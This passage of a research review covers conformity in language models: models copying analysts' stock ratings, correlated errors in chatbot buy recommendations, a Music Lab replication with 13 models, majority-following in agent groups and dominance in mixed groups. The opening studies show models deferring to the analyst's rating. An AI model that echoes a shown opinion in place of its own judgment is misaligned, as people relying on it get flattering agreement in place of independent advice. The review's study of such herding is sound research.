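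| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 34.2% | 36.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.1% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 32.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |

When shown the rating, nearly every model was as accurate as the analysts, which is expected because the models mostly repeated the analysts' ratings. Adding the filter made all six of these models more accurate than removing the rating alone. With the filter, the small open model Yi-1.5-9B was the most accurate, at 37.7%.

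Hu and Zhao take the improvement as a sign of more independent thinking, but it could also come from more cautious ratings. A model given fewer enthusiastic sentences will probably answer "neutral" more often, which alone raises its score. Random guessing with 60% "neutral" answers would be right in 36% of cases, about the same as most of the filtered results. Comparing each model with random guessing that used the same mix of ratings would show whether the model had become better at picking shares.

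The filter can also remove important facts that appear in strongly opinionated sentences. Deleting the same number of sentences at random would show whether the opinions were the problem or shorter reports are easier to judge.

Gemma-7B's accuracy of 26.7% is hard to explain. A model that always answered "bullish" would score 30%. Gemma-7B's answers agreed with the analyst in 88% of cases without the rating and 98% with it, so at most about 15% of them could have changed. For accuracy to fall by six points, over 40% of those changes would have to be from right to wrong, and none from wrong to right. Several other small models show a similar drop, which makes the accuracy results less dependable than the agreement results.

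Hu and Zhao also retrained three small models to prefer independent answers over ones that followed the analyst. Qwen3-8B then reached 38.2%, the highest of the three. The researchers produced the preferred answers by giving a model the correct label and asking it to reason towards that label. The training therefore rewarded matching later returns as well as ignoring the analyst, and it may have taught the models that "neutral" is the most common label.

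### Agreement without copying

Models can also agree without seeing anyone else's opinion. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) analysed daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed companies, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. A trading system asked each model separately. On 189 occasions, all three gave a "buy" or "sell" for the same company on the same day. All three said "buy" in 97.0% of these cases when the market had risen over the previous month, and in 95.6% when it had fallen.

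Three advisers who agree are worth more than one only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each is right 60.1% of the time, the average for these models, where a correct "buy" means that the price was higher about a month later. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right whenever all three were right or exactly two were:

0.601³ + 3 × 0.601² × 0.399 ≈ 64.9%

A majority vote of the three models was right 59.9% of the time, no better than a single model, because the models made mostly the same errors. Zhang found a correlation of 0.96 between their errors, where 1 would mean that they always erred on the same occasions. By a standard formula, the three models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03 independent advisers.

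The sample makes the models look more alike than they were. Zhang left out "hold" recommendations, so a case counts only if all three models recommended buying or selling. Over the whole period, 27.5% of DeepSeek's recommendations were "sell", compared with 8.5% of Gemini's and 1.8% of Claude's. Most of DeepSeek's "sell" recommendations must have come when at least one other model gave neither a "buy" nor a "sell", so they were excluded from the comparison. The results also come from one group of companies over nine months, and the monthly periods overlap.

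It is also hard to say how much of the agreement is bias, because share prices rise more often than they fall and a sensible adviser could recommend buying most of the time. Shares in the listed companies rose in 53% of the monthly periods that began after a rising market and 62% of those that began after a fall. The unanimous buys did somewhat better, at 62% and 69%. But in the rising markets, Claude's and Gemini's recommendations overall were right only 48% and 50% of the time, although nearly all of them were buys. Buying companies from the list at random would have done slightly better, which suggests that these two models leaned towards "buy" without much ability to pick companies whose shares would rise.

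An investor who hears "buy" from three chatbots has therefore learned little more than from the first. The trading game leaves out this problem because a computer draws each trader's signal separately. If many investors rely on a few models to interpret the same news, their signals will be alike from the start, a possibility that Hansen and Lee also raise. The investors would then all buy at once even if each followed their own signal, as the models did in the game.

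## Groups of models that see each other's choices

In most conformity tests, researchers write the peers' answers, so those answers stay fixed. When models instead see what earlier models chose, each choice adds to what the next model sees. An option that gets ahead by luck can then attract more choices just because it is ahead. Researchers can't tell from one run whether this has happened, since the winner may have been the best option. They need several runs from the same starting point, plus one in which no model sees the others' choices.

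### Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts made this comparison with people. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to as many as they liked and download them for free.

In each of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine separate markets, which they called worlds. Eight were influence worlds of about 700 people each, where participants saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The ninth was an independent world of about 1,400 people who saw no counts, so their downloads show which songs people liked without influence from others.

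The first experiment showed the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, the influence worlds listed them from most to least downloaded. In both experiments, the download counts made popular songs more popular and success harder to predict. Both effects were stronger with the ordered list. The songs that did best in the independent world rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

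### How the human charts recovered

An early lead may not last. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) points out that a worse option stays ahead only if later people choose it at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose only 15% of people would choose A over B on their own, but by chance 95% of the first group choose A. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and to the crowd, 55% of that group will choose A. If the groups are the same size, A's overall share drops to 75%, so only 45% of the third group choose A, and the lead keeps shrinking even though it influences every later group.

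Van de Rijt split the downloads in each Music Lab influence world into an earlier and a later half, and compared the ranking of songs in each half with the ranking in the independent world. The later half matched better in 15 of the 16 worlds. With songs in random order, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, almost the 0.79 he would expect if people had ignored the counts. With the ordered list, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with an expected 0.75.

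The counts may even have helped listeners find good songs. Early listeners had no guide to which of the 48 songs to try, so many missed the best ones. Later listeners mostly tried popular songs, which tended to be good. In a further experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the chart partway through, so that the most popular song appeared last with the lowest count. Van de Rijt found that better songs always regained ground afterwards, though the experiment ended before they had all recovered.

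### The same market with language models

In October 2026, Hashemi and colleagues adapted Music Lab for 13 models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have read about them in training, and supplied only the titles and lyrics. Each agent was a model with an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music. It acted once:

1. It saw all 48 titles and picked four.
2. It read the lyrics of those four and decided whether to recommend each one.
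3. Each recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each, for a total of 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 overall. Eight of the influence worlds had weak influence, where agents saw the counts but the titles were in random order. The other eight had strong influence, where the titles were also sorted by count. The models included five reasoning models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and eight conversational ones, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 3. All were well behind the best models of December 2026.

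### Divergence and unpredictability

A song's market share is its share of all the recommendations in a world. Hashemi and colleagues calculated two main measures from market shares.

Divergence measures how far an influence world has moved from the independent world. If p(i) is song i's share in the influence world and q(i) its share in the independent world, then:

divergence = sum over all songs of p(i) × log(p(i) / q(i))

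(The researchers first added half a recommendation to every song's count, to avoid dividing by zero.)

Unpredictability measures how much the influence worlds differ from each other. For each song, one takes the difference in market share between every pair of worlds, ignoring the sign, and averages over the pairs and then over the songs:

unpredictability = average of |share in one world − share in another|

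A market with two songs shows the difference between the measures:

| World | Song X | Song Y | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 40% | |
| Influence 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.09 |
| Influence 2 | 30% | 70% | 0.18 |

With natural logarithms, the divergence of the first influence world is 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.4) = 0.23 − 0.14 = 0.09. Each song's share differs by 50 percentage points between the influence worlds, so unpredictability is 0.5. If both worlds had ended at 80% and 20%, each would have a divergence of 0.09, but unpredictability would be zero because the crowd would have changed the result in the same way both times.

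With 48 songs, unpredictability is a small number because most songs have small shares. Multiplying it by 24, half the number of songs, gives the share of recommendations that would have to move to other songs to make two worlds alike.

### What happened in the models' markets

The models' average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The ratio fell because sorting the list more than tripled people's divergence, while it raised the models' by about 65%. Conversational models diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 nearly matched people under strong influence, whereas Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

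Under strong influence, the conversational models had an average unpredictability of 0.029, which means that about 70% of recommendations would have to change to make two typical worlds match, compared with 7% for two random halves of the independent world. For reasoning models, that share was about 37%, a little above the human level. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

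Hashemi and colleagues also correlated the market shares under influence with those in the independent world, and the choices of the first 30 agents in each world with those of later agents. The table gives both correlations under strong influence for people and some of the models. The capability score comes from a published index that combines tests of coding, science and other skills.

| Population | Capability score | Correlation with independent world | Correlation of first 30 with the rest |
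|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano | 19 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

In Gemma 3 4B's worlds, the first 30 agents settled almost everything, and what the other agents would have chosen independently hardly mattered.

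More capable models diverged less. The rank correlation between capability and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect of capability is hard to separate from that of reasoning, because the reasoning models had an average capability score of 32 and the conversational ones 11. GPT-5 nano's results suggest that a reasoning step isn't enough by itself to keep divergence low. Under strong influence, every other reasoning model diverged less than all the conversational models, but GPT-5 nano, which also has a low capability score, diverged at least as much as one or more of them.

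The models' markets did not reliably correct themselves. From the first half of the recommendations to the second, the match with the independent ranking improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. GPT-5's charts needed little correction because they stayed close to its independent choices, but Gemma 3 4B's charts were far from its independent choices and stayed there. The markets might still have corrected themselves after the 720th agent.

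### How fair is the comparison with people?

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a rough benchmark, because the two experiments differ in several ways.

People listened to music and downloaded songs for themselves, whereas the models read lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song to others. A high count is relevant to that decision because it suggests that others like the song. There is also no right answer about which song should win. Moving towards popular songs was therefore not clearly an error for any single agent, though a count that grew from 30 early choices is much weaker evidence than it looks.

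Each model agent assessed four songs, close to the human averages of 3.8 and 3.6, but the median human participant listened to one song and downloaded none, according to the supplement to the study by Salganik and colleagues. At the average rate, the first 30 people in an ordered-list world would have made about 42 downloads, spread over 48 songs, while 30 model agents could make up to 120 recommendations. The early human choices are therefore noisier, which makes them look less influential. When model agents could assess 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75.

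Every agent in a world ran the same model, and the assigned personalities did not make the agents as varied as people. Even without seeing counts, the models concentrated their recommendations on fewer songs than people did. On a scale from 0, where all songs are equally popular, to nearly 1, where one song gets everything, inequality in the independent worlds averaged 0.45 for models and 0.19 for people.

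This can inflate the models' divergence, because the formula gives extra weight to songs that were rarely chosen in the independent world. A song that rises to a 30% share adds 0.81 to the sum if it started at 2%, but 1.50 if it started at 0.2%. Part of the ninefold gap may therefore reflect the models' more uneven starting tastes. The gap is smaller for unpredictability, which is calculated without the independent shares. Conversational models were a little more than twice as unpredictable as people.

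Another difference may make the human figure too high. Even when the list was in random order, people picked songs near the top much more often than most of the models did. When the list is sorted by popularity, people with this habit download the leading songs more often even if they ignore the counts. Hashemi and colleagues therefore argue that the strong-influence result exaggerates people's response to popularity, and that the real gap between models and people is probably larger. This conclusion depends on the models not paying more attention to the top of the list when counts appear, which could be tested by listing the songs from least to most popular.

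A song's position can't explain the results under weak influence, where the order was random. Giving people the same lyrics, questions and number of songs as the models would remove most of the other doubts. The contrast with the trading game, where models herded less than people, also suggests that the format matters.

### When a group gets stuck

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how strongly models respond to a majority and used this to predict whether a group would recover from a bad start. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as renewable energy versus fossil fuels and cats versus dogs. Each group had 50 agents running the same model. At each step, one agent, with no memory of its own earlier opinion, saw a list of the other agents' opinions and stated which one it supported.

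Let m be the share of the group supporting A minus the share supporting B. The chance that the next agent supports A closely followed this curve:

P(A) = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × (m + h)))

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning, which is positive if they prefer A. Suppose h is 0.1, a slight preference for A:

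| Current support for A | Chance of choosing A, β = 1.2 | Chance of choosing A, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% | 6% |

With weaker conformity, support for A recovers from 10%, because the next agent chooses it 16% of the time. With stronger conformity, support falls further. The more conformist group prefers A when it starts evenly divided, but stays with B if B starts far enough ahead. Van de Rijt described the same condition for people.

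By this calculation, a group could get stuck on the side it does not favour for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested this prediction on 20 pairs per model, starting each group with 95% support for the side it did not favour. The curve correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that moved back to the side they favoured.

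The paper calls this outcome "collective misalignment", a strong term for a group preference for dogs. The prompt contained no arguments, so the agents had little information besides the list. The result shows that such a group can preserve an accidental majority, but it gives little evidence about what would happen if the agents could examine the question themselves.

Larger models in the same family tended to follow the majority more, although the difference was large only for Qwen2.5. This seems to conflict with the song experiment, where more capable models were more independent. More capable models may make better use of whatever the prompt contains. The prompt included the lyrics in the song experiment, but here it was almost entirely other agents' opinions. Reasoning may also explain the conflict, because De Marzo and colleagues turned it off or kept it to a minimum, whereas the most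 independent models in the song experiment were reasoning models. Nobody has tested either explanation.

### What each agent can see

In a real network, each agent sees only some of the other agents. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulated 1,000 agents, all running one small model, Mistral 7B. The agents decided whether to share political posts, and each saw how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post.

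The same proportion of accounts sharing a post had very different effects depending on the total number of accounts. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 out of 10 accounts had shared it, but 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 out of 100 had. Testing only one group size can therefore give a poor forecast for a network where some agents follow many more accounts than others. When Baumann and Starnini measured the response separately for each number of accounts, they could predict fairly accurately how far a post would spread.

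The agents could not withdraw a post once they had shared it, and those that declined to share it got another chance whenever more of their contacts did. The number of sharers could therefore never fall, so the experiment can't show whether a group would correct itself. The prompt also told the agents to maximise engagement, which may have encouraged sharing.

### Mixed groups of models

One model can dominate a group that combines different models. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 24 agents had to choose among meaningless five-letter labels. A third of them ran a large model, a third a medium one and a third a small one, all from the same family. Each agent began with a memory of 20 entries, all showing its own model's label. In each round, one agent named a label and another added it to its memory, replacing the oldest entry.

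In all seven families tested, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Qwen 3.5, the group most often settled on the strongest model's label. When only two models from a family took part, the group settled on the stronger one's label 67% to 83% of the time. The results were much closer for three models of similar size from different families, with the group settling on their labels in 39%, 36% and 25% of trials.

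Minegishi and colleagues explain this by how strongly a model amplifies the majority label in its memory. If 60% of the entries are one label, a strong amplifier will name that label more than 60% of the time. Since each model's memory starts full of its own label, a strong amplifier is slower than the others to switch labels. No label was correct, so the stronger model's influence did not come from being right. A capable model could spread a mistake in the same way.

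The way a group is organised can also favour one model. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a central agent collected answers from two branches, one of which ran the same model as the central agent. The central agent agreed with that branch more often. Copies of a model tend to reach the same conclusions anyway, so this need not mean that the central agent gave extra weight to answers from its own model.

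Mixed groups did better when there was a right answer and the models could discuss it. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), each group of three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) estimated how many plastic discs were in a jar. The models first answered alone, then exchanged short messages until they agreed on a number.

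The agreed number was modestly more accurate than the average of the three original estimates. The typical error, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. Seeing the other models' numbers without discussion also improved the estimates, though by less. Groups of three copies of one model showed no detectable gain from discussion, probably because copies produce few different ideas.

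When the same method was used to forecast the 2026 football World Cup, the discussion groups' combined forecasts were more accurate than the average of the independent forecasts for 31 of 44 events. But Gemini alone was more accurate than the mixed groups, both on this task and on the jars. When the models judged 100 scientific papers, however, Claude was the most accurate and Gemini the least, so choosing the best model in advance would have required knowing which model suited each task.
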